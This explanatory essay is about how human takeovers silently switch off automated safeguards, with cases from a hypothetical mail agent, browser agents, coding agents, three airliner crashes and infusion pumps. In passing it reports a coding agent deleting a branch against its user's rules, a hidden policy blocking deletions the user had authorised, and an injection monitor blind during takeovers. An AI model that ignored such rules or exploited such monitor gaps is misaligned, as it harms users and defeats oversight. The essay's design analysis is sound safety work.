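# When human intervention switches off an AI system's safeguards

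## How can taking control switch off a protection?

Many automated systems have protections, which are functions that block, limit or warn of dangerous actions. An airliner's autopilot, for example, has speed limits. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering mail or running code, may have to pass a check before it sends anything. Engineers call this kind of protection a guardrail. Some protections work only while the automation is in charge, so when a person takes over part of the task, these protections can stop working without anyone deciding to turn them off.

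Suppose that Mira, a sales manager, has an agent that answers customers' mail. A scan checks each message the agent is about to send and holds it if it contains confidential data. One morning Mira notices a wrong delivery date in a draft, so she takes over the mail window, corrects the date and presses Send. The agent had also accidentally pasted another customer's price list further down the message. The scan would have caught it, but it runs only on messages the agent sends. Because Mira sent this one, the price list goes out. When she gives the window back to the agent, the scan runs as usual on the next message.

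Mira changed the system's mode when she took over. A mode is a setting that determines what effect an input has or which protections are active. Sending triggered a scan and then a dispatch when the agent controlled the window, but only the dispatch when Mira did. The scan was a protection tied to a mode, meaning one that runs only while a particular mode or controller is active. Mira thought the scan was running, so her click was a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode.

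A takeover happens when a person assumes control of some or all of a task that the automation was doing. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes it from interruption, in which the user only pauses or stops the agent. An interruption leaves no actions to check, but after a takeover the person continues the work, and a check on the agent's commands can miss what the person does.

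Mira took control of one window and left the agent the rest of the inbox. This is mixed control, in which a person controls some parts of a task and the automation controls the rest, or both act on the same part. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, trace the older terms "shared control" and "traded control" to Sheridan and Verplank, who wrote in 1978 that a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time and trade it when they work on it at different times. Mixed control can contain both. For example, a driver may share control of the steering with a system that applies guiding forces to the wheel, while trading control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car in front.

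Control returns from the person to the automation at the handback. In Mira's case, the handback restored the scan for later messages, but nothing went back to scan the one she had already sent.

### Where the idea of mode error comes from

The psychologist Donald Norman studied the problem on an office photocopier with an attachment that required a plastic card and a budget number before it would copy. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) lists the mistakes people made when using it. One common mistake was the mode error, which Norman described as believing the task to be in one mode when it is actually in another. He found the same error in flying, where his example was pressurising a refuelling system while the probe is extended. Norman also noticed that people checked the copier's settings mainly when they wanted something unusual. Otherwise they assumed, often wrongly, that the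 defaults applied. He classed this separately as a default error, but Mira's case combines the two, because the scan had always been on and so she had no reason to check it.

Norman classed mode errors as slips. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as an error in which the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. Mira meant to send a corrected, harmless message. The classification matters for the remedy, because a lecture on confidentiality would have taught her nothing new.

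A photocopier changes mode when somebody presses a button, but cockpit automation can also change mode by itself. In the 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods extended the analysis of mode error to such automation. According to de Winter and colleagues' summary, they found that mode errors become more likely when the automation has many modes and when conditions in the environment can trigger a change. The person then has to keep track of changes that nobody commanded. A takeover can cause such a change even though a person starts it. Mira commanded only a change in who edits the text, but this also changed what the scan covers.

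The user is only partly to blame for this. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a joint breakdown of human and machine, in which the user loses track of the configuration and the system interprets the same input differently in different configurations. Mira's lapse would have been harmless if the scan had been a protection at the point of action, one that checks each command just before it takes effect, whoever issued it.

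In one sense, Mira knew which mode she was in, because she had pressed the takeover button herself. Her trouble was understanding how that mode behaved. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, distinguishes this difficulty from misidentifying the current mode. Yan (2026) draws much the same distinction in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, using reports about AI coding agents. Yan argues that besides knowing which mode is on, a person needs to be able to tell what each visible control covers and which part of the agent enforces it. A label reading "You are in control" would have identified the mode without showing what each control covered.

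### Four ways for the protection to stop

Mira could tell only that the scan did not happen. Any of four mechanisms could have caused this, and fixing one may not help with the others.

**A protection built into an automatic controller stops working when a person takes over.** The controller works out a command, compares it with a limit, adjusts it if necessary and passes it on. The comparison happens only when this routine runs. A person who takes the controls issues commands by another route, so those commands aren't compared with the limit, even though nobody has switched the comparison off. Mira's scan would work this way if it were part of the agent's procedure for sending.

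The same dependence appears in the US airworthiness rule for flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power (autothrust). The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, requires a means of keeping the aircraft's speed within an acceptable margin of the normal range "when the flight guidance system is in use". This duty applies only while the system is in use, although manufacturers can exceed the minimum and other regulations also apply, including one on overspeed alerts. The technology does not impose this limit. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which is guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, on acceptable ways of complying with the rule, allows for autothrust that engages by itself when the speed becomes unsafe.

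**A rule switches the protection off when it detects human input.** The protection could have kept working, but a designer decided that it should yield. An autopilot of this design measures the force on the pilot's controls and disengages when that force passes a threshold, which also switches off any protection that depends on the autopilot. The FAA recommends disengagement when the crew applies a significant force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds at the control column or wheel has counted as significant outside the approach phase. A gentle bump from a pilot getting into the seat should not be enough, and some aircraft have higher thresholds for approach and landing to avoid nuisance disengagements.

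A threshold of this kind measures how hard the pilot pushes, not how much of the autopilot's work the pilot wants to take on. A pilot who swerves to avoid another aircraft wants to change the flight path briefly and may not want to give up anything else. Autothrust can follow a different rule. The FAA accepts designs in which it stays engaged while the pilot pushes against it and designs in which it disengages, so two aircraft can keep different functions running after the same hand movement. In an office, the trigger might be a keystroke. If Mira's mail program suspended the scan as soon as somebody typed, to avoid examining half-finished sentences, and resumed it only at the handback, correcting one date would be enough to let the price list through.

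**The takeover cuts off the data that the protection needs.** The protection may still be switched on, and a status display may still show it as active, but it receives no data. Browser agents are the clearest example. When OpenAI launched its agent Operator, it said in *Introducing Operator* that the agent would ask the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and that it would not collect or screenshot what the user entered during the takeover. Its successor, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, kept this arrangement. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent used screenshots to see web pages, and the system captured none while the user controlled the browser.

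OpenAI also listed monitoring for prompt injection among that agent's safeguards. Prompt injection is text planted in a web page or message to trick an agent into following an attacker's instructions. A monitor that worked only from screenshots would have had nothing to examine during a takeover, so it would have missed even a deceptive page that the user was looking at. This is an inference from how the product handled data, and no known incident confirms it. It also does not apply to every product. Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop, logs the user's clicks, typing and key presses during a takeover in the same format as its own actions, according to its *Takeover Mode* documentation. A protection could read that log, although the recorded key presses may well include passwords.

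**The designers left the protection out because they assumed the person would do the checking.** They may have reasoned that a sales manager knows what is confidential and needs no scan. Mira did know, but she was looking at a date rather than checking for confidential information.

Norman used the term "coupling" for a link between an operation in one system and an operation in another. He observed that designers often assume, without making it explicit, that the operator is responsible for the coupling. On the photocopier, nothing depended on removing the budget card from the slot at the end, and people frequently left it there. His examples from flying include taking off with the flaps wrongly set and landing with the wheels up. The aircraft allows both, and only the pilot's memory links lowering the wheels to landing.

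Confirmation requests rest on a similar assumption. In OpenAI's cloud browser, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm before making a payment or booking itself, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A user who takes over and presses the payment button seems to consent by pressing it, so asking her to confirm would seem pointless. But OpenAI also presents takeover as the solution when ChatGPT gets stuck. The agent might fill in the quantity, address and delivery option, then fail to get past a pop-up. If the user closes the pop-up and pays, she has consented to a purchase whose details she may never have read, and a summary before payment would have been useful.

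### Why taking over a part can be worse than taking over the whole

The table shows Mira's case at the moment she presses Send. Its last column also includes a limit on messages per hour and a warning about unfamiliar addresses, two other protections in the same invented system.

| Part of the task | Who commands it | Which protections are live |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the other customers | Agent | Confidentiality scan; hourly limit |
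| Choosing the recipient of this message | Agent, before the takeover | Warning about unfamiliar addresses |
| Pasting in the price list | Agent, before the takeover | None at this step, because the scan was due at sending |
| Correcting the delivery date | Mira | None |
| Sending this message | Mira | None |

The damage comes from the price list, which the agent could paste in unchecked because a scan would normally follow. The takeover removed that scan. It is acceptable for an agent to draft freely if its messages are scanned later, and for a person to skip the scan on mail she wrote herself. The partial takeover combined the two practices, so the agent's draft went out unscanned. The scan was still running on every other message, so any on-screen indicator that showed it as active was accurate.

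Suppose 100 out of 10,000 drafts contain confidential data. When the agent is in charge, the scan catches 95 of them and 5 leak. In a full takeover, the company turns off the agent's sending altogether and tells Mira that no scan is running. She reads every message through and catches 80, so 20 leak. If she instead takes over each message just before it is sent, wrongly believing that the scan is still on, she checks only the line she wants to change. She catches 10, and 90 leak.

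The comparison depends on how far Mira's attention drops. If she read as closely in the third arrangement as in the second, 20 messages would leak in both, and partial takeover would be the better choice because the address warning and the hourly limit would still help. Partial takeover is worse specifically when the person relies on the automation for a job it has stopped doing. Experiments on whether people notice mode changes are relevant to how often that happens.

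Divided work can go wrong in this way even without a computer. Norman describes a fire in an aircraft's right engine. The co-pilot turned off the alarm and the pilot shut down the engine, but neither pulled the fire extinguisher handle, because each thought the other had done it. A pilot cannot ask an automated system what it has done the way they could ask a co-pilot, so the display has to show this. De Winter and colleagues report that drivers may struggle to understand which of a car's subsystems, such as lane-keeping, emergency braking and traffic-light detection, are active. The FAA advises that if an autopilot can engage separately for pitch and roll, each axis should have its own indication. It adds that mode displays alone may be too unclear, or not compelling enough, to make crews aware of a change, especially under high workload. The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013 showed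 how dangerous it is to lose track of whether the automation is controlling speed.

### Broken protections and deliberate overrides

Mira's scan was never broken. It would have stopped the same message if the agent had sent it a minute earlier. This comparison is a practical way to tell a protection tied to a mode from a broken one, which fails even when the conditions for it to work are met.

Yan has real examples of both among 30 episodes reconstructed from public complaints about three coding agents. In one episode, the protection was broken. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, wrote 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands, such as deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository). The tool listed the rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. In another episode, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing silently disabled the user's permissions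 and hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points, for example to check an action) for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. Nobody took over from the agent, but as in Mira's case, a person changed a setting for one purpose and lost a protection that served another.

Yan counts 3 episodes in which a control failed although the user had understood it correctly, and 17 in which a control existed but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it. One researcher chose and coded the cases, with a preference for well-documented ones, so the counts don't measure how common either failure is. The 17 also include many kinds of hidden coverage besides protections lost through a change of mode. Still, given these counts, repairing faulty controls seems unlikely to resolve most complaints of this sort.

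An override, by contrast, is a person's deliberate decision to let an action through even though a protection has flagged or blocked it. Mira did not override anything, because no protection flagged or blocked the action. In aviation, however, the FAA uses the word for any crew action that opposes or alters what the flight guidance system is doing without first disengaging it, so a pilot can override the system without thinking about a protection.

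The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 comes closer to an override in the narrow sense. The plant's high-pressure emergency pumps had started automatically, and at one point the operators turned them off. Norman notes that they had learned to do this in other situations to avoid damaging the equipment. This looks much like a mode error, because the action was right in those situations and wrong in this one. But the operators knew they were switching off the pumps. Showing them the pumps' status more clearly would not have changed their decision, though better information about the reactor might have. Deciding when people should be able to switch off a protection is a separate problem from preventing protections from switching off without notice.

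### Why designers tie protections to modes

Designers have good reasons for letting protections switch off when a person takes over. The most obvious is that the automation itself may be malfunctioning. The rule in the eCFR requires each pilot to have a quick means of disengaging the autopilot, located on the control wheel or its equivalent, and its limits on hazardous deviations assume that the pilot will begin to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time. A protection that depends on a faulty sensor or program could prevent that correction.

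Problems can also arise if a pilot pushes steadily against an autopilot that stays engaged. The automatic trim (which adjusts the control surfaces to relieve steady forces) may run in the opposite direction, and the aircraft can then lurch when the autopilot disengages. The FAA warns against this, and one way to avoid it is for the autopilot to disengage promptly when the pilot pushes hard. The regulations also require disengagement to set off a warning that the crew can both see and hear, but Mira got no such warning.

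Browser agents stop taking screenshots when the user takes control mainly for privacy. A user typing a bank password has good reason not to want the agent to see it, and OpenAI says that stopping the screenshots protects passwords and other sensitive data. Another reason is the user's authority. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* supports takeover because it lets users reassert their own interests without waiting for the agent to decide when to involve them. A protection that stays on can get in the way of that. In three of Yan's episodes, the software blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. Some of these users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but they still could not get single files deleted because a hidden policy overrode the setting on their screen.

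These reasons are sound, but each justifies switching off only a particular function for a limited time, and a takeover often switches off much more. A password needs to be hidden only during sign-in, which doesn't justify leaving outgoing mail unscanned afterwards. A narrower arrangement is possible. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user signs in through a separate form whose contents the model cannot see, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the form appears. Similarly, a car's emergency braking can act while a human is driving. The concern about two controllers fighting applies to steering and thrust, where both act on the same thing, but much less to a scan that reads a finished message and can only hold it back.

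## What happened when pilots took partial control?

In three airliner accidents, someone in the cockpit intervened in one part of the automation and unintentionally switched off a protection. Flight recorders captured all three accidents, so investigators could work out what the crews did and which functions they lost. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a seawall 77 seconds after losing the protection.

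### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people on board, reached San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in clear weather. The captain flying it had previously flown the Airbus A320 and had about 45 hours on the 777. The pilot supervising him was on his first trip as an instructor. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the captain had to manage the descent without it, and the plane was too high.

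The 777's autothrottle, a form of autothrust that moves the thrust levers, protected the aircraft's speed in two ways. In its speed mode, it held the speed the pilots had selected. If it was inactive and the aircraft became too slow, it would switch itself on and add power, a function pilots call wake-up. Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014) that wake-up required the speed to be 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. The pilots' target speed for this landing was 137 knots and the reference speed was 132, so wake-up would have come at 124.

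To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to an altitude set on a panel. He had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an NTSB investigator said the captain had apparently forgotten this setting, made less than a minute earlier. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that cuts power to the motors that move the levers. From then on, the autothrottle did not maintain the selected speed and would not activate automatically at a low speed.

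The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (AAR-14/01, 2014). The aviation writer James Albright reprints long extracts from it, including the timeline used for this table.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 to 77 | About 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Captain disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle; autothrottle enters HOLD |
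| 35 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed is exactly on target, but the engines are still at idle |
| 26 | 331 ft | 130 knots | Speed is now below the reference speed |
| 19 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Speed is now below the wake-up threshold |
| 11 | 124 ft | 114 knots | Low-speed caution chimes |
| 7 | About 90 ft | 110 knots | Instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 ft | 103 knots | Lowest speed |
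| 0 | Seawall | 106 knots | Engines are almost back at full power |

The crash killed three passengers.

The captain pulled the levers back to stop a climb he did not want, and he still expected the automation to control the speed. Five seconds after the change to HOLD, he set the target speed to 137 knots, but this setting no longer had any effect on the engines. As the aircraft slowed through 137 knots half a minute later, the instruments briefly showed the right speed, which may have made the approach look better than it was. The engines were turning at about 24% of their rated fan speed, but a stable approach needed about 56%.

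The word HOLD replaced THR (for "thrust") at the top of each pilot's main screen, with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing the autothrottle mode changes. Albright doubts that the word was as conspicuous as investigators tend to assume, because many other things around it compete for attention. He thinks the levers were a better cue. The autothrottle physically moves them, so a captain who kept a hand on them would have felt that they were still at idle.

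The caution chime was little help because it came at about the last moment when it could have been useful. Tests during the investigation showed that a pilot who began to climb away 11 seconds before impact would probably have missed the ground. The NTSB notes that this alert was meant for cruise, where an aircraft has height to spare. Near the ground, an alert would have to allow for the low altitude and the seconds that idling engines take to build up power.

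The crew could also have restored the speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which draws guidance bars on the display. With the autopilot disconnected, switching both off even for a moment would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of doing this on visual approaches, then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight, the instructor switched off the captain's but left his own on. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, adds that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the habit.

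### Why a connected autothrottle gave less protection

Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB at the time and later its chairman, describes a paradox in an article for Informa Markets: pilots who had apparently given up more of the automation were better protected. If a pilot disconnected the autothrottle with the switch on the levers, it would reactivate and add power when the aircraft became slow, but it would not do so if it was still connected and in HOLD.

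The NTSB's findings support the second half of this. The investigators concluded that wake-up, had it been available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. The speed fell through 124 knots at about that point, which is consistent with their estimate. The first half is true only if "disconnected" means inactive with the arming switches still on. According to technical text quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *777 THR mode logic*, the function works when the autothrottle is "armed and not activated", so a pilot who also turned off those switches would have had no wake-up. The wording also suggests that HOLD was an exception because the autothrottle already counted as active, so there was nothing to activate.

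In older models, Cox explains, a pilot who wanted to adjust the power briefly had to disengage the autothrottle altogether. Boeing designed HOLD to let the pilot move the levers while the system stayed engaged. That is a sensible way to decide who moves the levers, but it isn't a reason to stop the protection against flying too slowly as well.

The captain had seen wake-up work in a simulator and told investigators that it had "astonished" him, but nobody had shown him the exception there. He believed that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed as soon as he released the levers. He also believed that the 777 had something like the A320's alpha floor, which automatically adds full power as an aircraft nears a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

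Other pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. The NTSB asked several Asiana instructors what it would do in this situation, and they gave different answers. One had learned only after the crash that HOLD gave no low-speed protection. Sumwalt asked a United Airlines captain the same question four years after the accident, when pilots widely knew the problem as the "FLCH trap" (FLCH is the label for flight level change), and the captain got it wrong. A NASA safety bulletin warns crews that some autothrottles provide low-speed protection in every mode and others do not, so experience on one aircraft type can mislead a pilot on another.

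It is less clear how much Boeing had told pilots. Sumwalt writes that neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training mentioned the exception. But Asiana's chief 777 pilot told investigators that it was in Boeing's operations manual, and Cox says only that the manual was "less than clear". The NTSB concluded that the exception was "inadequately described". Cox also mentions an instructor who had encountered the exception several times and taught it to his students, including the captain of Flight 214. This weakens the captain's excuse a little, but it also suggests that teaching pilots about an exception in class isn't enough to make them remember it on a busy approach.

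An FAA pilot had seen the same behaviour on the Boeing 787. During certification flights, according to Aviation Week, a manoeuvre to avoid traffic interrupted a flight level change, the autothrottle went into HOLD, and the pilot noticed the speed falling. Boeing told the NTSB that it knew of no such events in airline service and that no airline had asked for a change.

### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

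The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA. Many concern rescue and survival. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the letter to the FAA, the relevant ones ask it to:

- require Boeing to improve 777 training, including a demonstration of the circumstances in which the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection;
- review how the 777's automation controls airspeed, and use the results to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive;
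- have specialists draw up requirements for low-energy alerts that suit the phase of flight.

According to AirlineReporter (2014), the NTSB asked Boeing for a warning in the manual about this sequence of events and for an airspeed alert that takes the phase of flight into account. It also told Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often.

Sumwalt proposed recommending that Boeing make the autothrottle activate automatically in HOLD mode, but the board outvoted him three to one. He reports that Boeing later made the change anyway. The company developed software version 17B in response to the accident, and the FAA describes it as a remedy for insufficient low-speed protection.

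On Flight 214, the automation had given up too much control when the pilot moved the levers. Version 17B then introduced the opposite fault. FlightGlobal describes an incident in which a 777 pilot broke off a landing and pushed the levers forward. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it stayed on and returned the levers to idle, and the aircraft became slow just when it needed to climb.

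Boeing corrected this in version 17C, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) made that version compulsory. Airlines have 36 months from 23 April 2024 to install it, so the deadline falls almost 14 years after the crash. The FAA had never made 17B compulsory. One obstacle is that the oldest computers cannot run the new software. The FAA estimates that about 100 of the 353 US-registered aircraft may need replacements, at up to $762,500 each in parts. Two airlines asked for 48 months for such aircraft, and the FAA refused.

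### AirAsia Flight 8501

Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Karimata Strait on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. The trouble began with a minor fault, a cracked solder joint in the electronics that limit how far the rudder can move. DW reports that the fault had caused 23 malfunctions in the preceding year, and it set off four cautions on the last flight. The crew handled the first three well, according to The Jakarta Post (2015).

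After the fourth, the pilots tried something else. The procedure called for them to reset the two Flight Augmentation Computers, which manage the rudder among other things, one after the other with switches on the overhead panel. Instead, somebody cut and restored the power to each computer at its circuit breaker. According to the accident summary *A320, en-route Karimata Strait Indonesia, 2014*, the captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier in response to the same fault. The official investigation by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes recorder data from that earlier reset (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2015). As with the pumps at Three Mile Island, people had learned an action in a situation where it did no harm. The breaker for the second computer is behind the co-pilot's seat, so it would have been hard to reset by accident.

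The evidence for the in-flight breaker reset is indirect. A Jakarta Post (2015) summary of the contributing factors says the flight data contained signatures similar to those of a breaker reset. Investigators had a good comparison in the data from three days earlier, so the inference seems sound, but the recorder does not show who reset the breaker.

Neither computer returned to normal. The autopilot and autothrust disengaged, and the flight controls changed from Normal Law to Alternate Law. These are Airbus's names for two sets of rules that computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal Law prevents the aircraft from stalling or banking beyond a fixed limit, whatever the pilot does with the stick, but in Alternate Law a pilot can stall it. The power interruption also left the rudder deflected by 2 degrees, which rolled the aircraft to a bank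 of 54 degrees while nobody was steering.

An attempt to clear a rudder caution disabled the autopilot, autothrust and stall protection together, leaving the pilots to fly a rolling aircraft by hand. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nobody did so for nine seconds. The co-pilot then kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, according to the BBC's *AirAsia probe*. KNKT concluded that the stall was beyond the crew's ability to recover from.

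These pilots had more notice than Asiana's. The cockpit display announced a fault in one computer and then in both, and when KNKT reproduced the two resets in a simulator, the messages ran to a second page. The stall warning still sounded, twice by KNKT's account, but the function that would have blocked the co-pilot's command was gone. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that after the accident KNKT asked Airbus for a better way for pilots to deal with multiple and repeated cautions, which had irritated somebody enough to use the circuit breakers.

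Air France Flight 447 ended in much the same way in 2009, but it lost its protections for a different reason. Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the controls reverted to Alternate Law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The computers had turned off the protections because the speed data was unreliable, not because of anything the pilots did. Changing how pilots take control would not have kept the protections on, but better probes or a way to estimate speed without probes might have.

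### Aeroflot Flight 593

Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia on 22 March 1994, killing all 75 people on board. The captain on duty, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, had let his two children take turns in his seat. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) describes a less obvious sequence of events than the popular version, in which his 15-year-old son, Eldar, switched off the autopilot. Investigators reconstructed the events from the recorders, a simulator and test flights.

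The autopilot kept the aircraft from banking too steeply by never commanding more than 30 degrees of bank, or 15 when following the planned route. Kudrinsky let Eldar turn the control wheel while he steered from behind the seat with the autopilot's heading knob. He then set the autopilot to return to the route. As it tried to level the wings, somebody was holding the wheel slightly to the right. The force built up for some seconds until it reached 11 to 13 kilograms. A torque limiter, which lets a pilot overpower the autopilot in an emergency, then disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft.

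Nothing else disconnected. The autopilot stayed on and continued to hold the altitude, and the autothrottle held the speed. No light or sound marked the change, and the display still showed the mode that the crew had selected. The Russian airworthiness standard called for a signal noticeable enough for pilots to detect such a change in time. The operating manual also misstated the force as 15 to 17 kilograms.

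An experienced pilot holding the wheel alone would have felt the autopilot release it. But the investigators concluded from the recordings that Eldar and the co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, were both holding their wheels, which are linked. Each felt only part of the force, and Piskarev could have attributed any change to the boy.

The aircraft began to roll to the right, at first too slowly for anyone to sense. About ten seconds after the disconnection, Eldar asked why it was turning. The pilots spent roughly the next ten seconds discussing whether the autopilot had entered a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. By then the bank had passed 45 degrees, the operating limit for the type. Piskarev did not turn the wheel the other way until the bank reached 63 degrees. The investigators judged that he could have recovered if he had acted at 40 degrees or less. That gave the crew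 roughly 20 seconds to act, although the aircraft was more than 10,000 metres up and took another two minutes to hit the ground.

The autopilot functions that stayed on made the situation worse. A banked aircraft needs more lift to hold its altitude, so the autopilot raised the nose as the roll increased. This brought the wing closer to a stall, and the investigators list it among the causes. If the whole autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft would probably have started to lose height, which the crew might have noticed sooner.

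The A310 also had its own automatic protection against too steep an angle to the air, which moved the tail to push the nose down. It acted only after the autopilot had disengaged completely, about 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected from the ailerons. In a test flight under manual control, the nose had also risen much more slowly, because an automatic stability system was active. The investigators don't say that the half-connected autopilot kept these functions from working, but the timing suggests that the aircraft had lost the protection of automatic flight without yet gaining the protections of manual flight.

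The altitude and autopilot alarms had priority over the stall warning, which sounded five seconds late and lasted only four seconds. The commission recommended that Russian specialists work with the designers to keep aircraft within their bank limits and to stop the autopilot from disengaging from the ailerons without warning.

### Which mechanism was at work

On Flight 214, a rule switched off the wake-up protection in response to human input: the captain's pull on the levers triggered HOLD, a mode in which wake-up could not activate. The designers' assumption that a pilot who moves the levers will also watch the speed probably contributed too. Boeing later changed the system so that a pilot can keep the levers where he wants them until the speed becomes dangerous, which shows that manual control did not require switching off the protection.

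Two mechanisms combined on Flight 593. The first was again a rule triggered by human input, in this case a mechanical torque limiter that disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons. The second was that the bank limit existed only in the autopilot's own commands, so it stopped working after the disconnection even though no rule had switched it off. A better threshold for the torque limiter would have made the disconnection rarer, but would have left the aircraft just as exposed when it happened.

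The AirAsia case fits the four mechanisms less neatly. It most resembles a takeover that cuts off the data a protection needs, but here the breakers cut power to computers on which several protections depended. The pilots probably did not think they were taking over. They were resetting a faulty component, and control of the aircraft passed to them as a side effect. The case is useful to anyone designing a confirmation step or a warning for takeovers, because these pilots would not have pressed a takeover button.

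### Was crew error the main cause?

The official findings strongly support this view. All four items in the NTSB's statement of probable cause for Flight 214 concern the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, failed to monitor the speed, and abandoned the landing too late. The NTSB lists the complexity of the automation only as a contributing factor. Cox points out that the autothrottle worked exactly as designed. The runway was in full view, and 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below the target and the instructor pushing the levers. He writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had added normal power at 500 feet. Boeing and Asiana both had an obvious interest in the answer. Boeing likewise cited "numerous cues" that alerted the crew, according to AIN (2014), while Asiana argued that the autothrottle and the late low-speed alert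 had contributed to the crash.

Cox is right that any of the three pilots could have prevented the crash, and a protection that works in every mode would not have excused the approach they flew. But their errors were ordinary. The NTSB notes that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so the Asiana crew did what most crews do when they continued. The captain went at least 24 seconds without checking his speed because he was concentrating on his height. Low-speed protection exists for that kind of lapse, but on this flight the action that led up to the lapse had also disabled the protection.

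A more difficult objection to blaming the design is that adding protections might make the next crew even less attentive. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring partly to reliance on automation, and the simulator demonstration of wake-up had given the captain more reason to rely on it. Because of this risk, the NTSB asked for more manual flying as well as better alerts. But the objection applies most strongly to a protection that works in most modes but not all, because pilots see it succeed often enough to trust it and seldom encounter the exception.

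The case for crew error is stronger for AirAsia, because the pilots departed from a written procedure and then held the aircraft in a stall. It is strongest for Aeroflot. The Russian investigators accused Kudrinsky and Piskarev of an "utterly careless and irresponsible disregard" of safety, although FlightGlobal reported that an early draft had blamed an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than pilot error or technical deficiencies. No design review would assume that a child is at the controls, but Piskarev was a qualified pilot who may never have learned that the autopilot could disengage from one axis while still controlling the others. The investigators thought that a warning could have alerted him in time.

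Accidents are also a poor guide to how often losing a protection matters. On the 777, every descent in flight level change put the autothrottle into HOLD once the thrust levers reached idle, and almost all of those flights landed normally.

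## What happens when clinicians step outside a device's protected mode?

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a vein at a set rate. Many log whether each infusion ran with or without dose limits, so they provide a better measure than accidents do of how often people work without a protection.

### How an infusion pump checks a dose

A "smart" pump holds a drug library, a list of drugs with the hospital's standard concentrations and dose limits for each. The nurse selects a drug and enters a dose, and the software checks the dose against the limits before the infusion starts. If the dose is beyond a soft limit, the nurse gets a warning and can override it. If it is beyond a hard limit, the infusion will not start until the nurse changes the dose.

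The nurse can also skip the library and program the pump by flow rate alone, which hospitals call basic mode. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports that this bypasses every safety feature except the volume to be infused.

Suppose a bag contains 16 micrograms of a drug per millilitre, and a patient weighing 80 kg needs 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The correct flow rate is 30 millilitres an hour (0.1 × 80 × 60 ÷ 16). If the nurse enters ten times the intended dose in the library, and the hard limit is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the pump will not start. If she works out the rate herself in basic mode and types 300 instead of 30, the pump starts and delivers ten times the intended dose. A rate of 300 millilitres an hour is normal for a bag of salt water, and the software has no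 drug, concentration or weight from which to calculate a dose.

Two of the four mechanisms apply here. In basic mode, the nurse's command bypasses the dose check, which could not run anyway because the nurse has not identified the drug. Keeping the check on would therefore achieve nothing unless the nurse also identified the drug.

Michelle Mandrack of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, says in a notice from the safety organisation ECRI that failing to use the dose check has often led to pump errors.

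### How often nurses bypass the library

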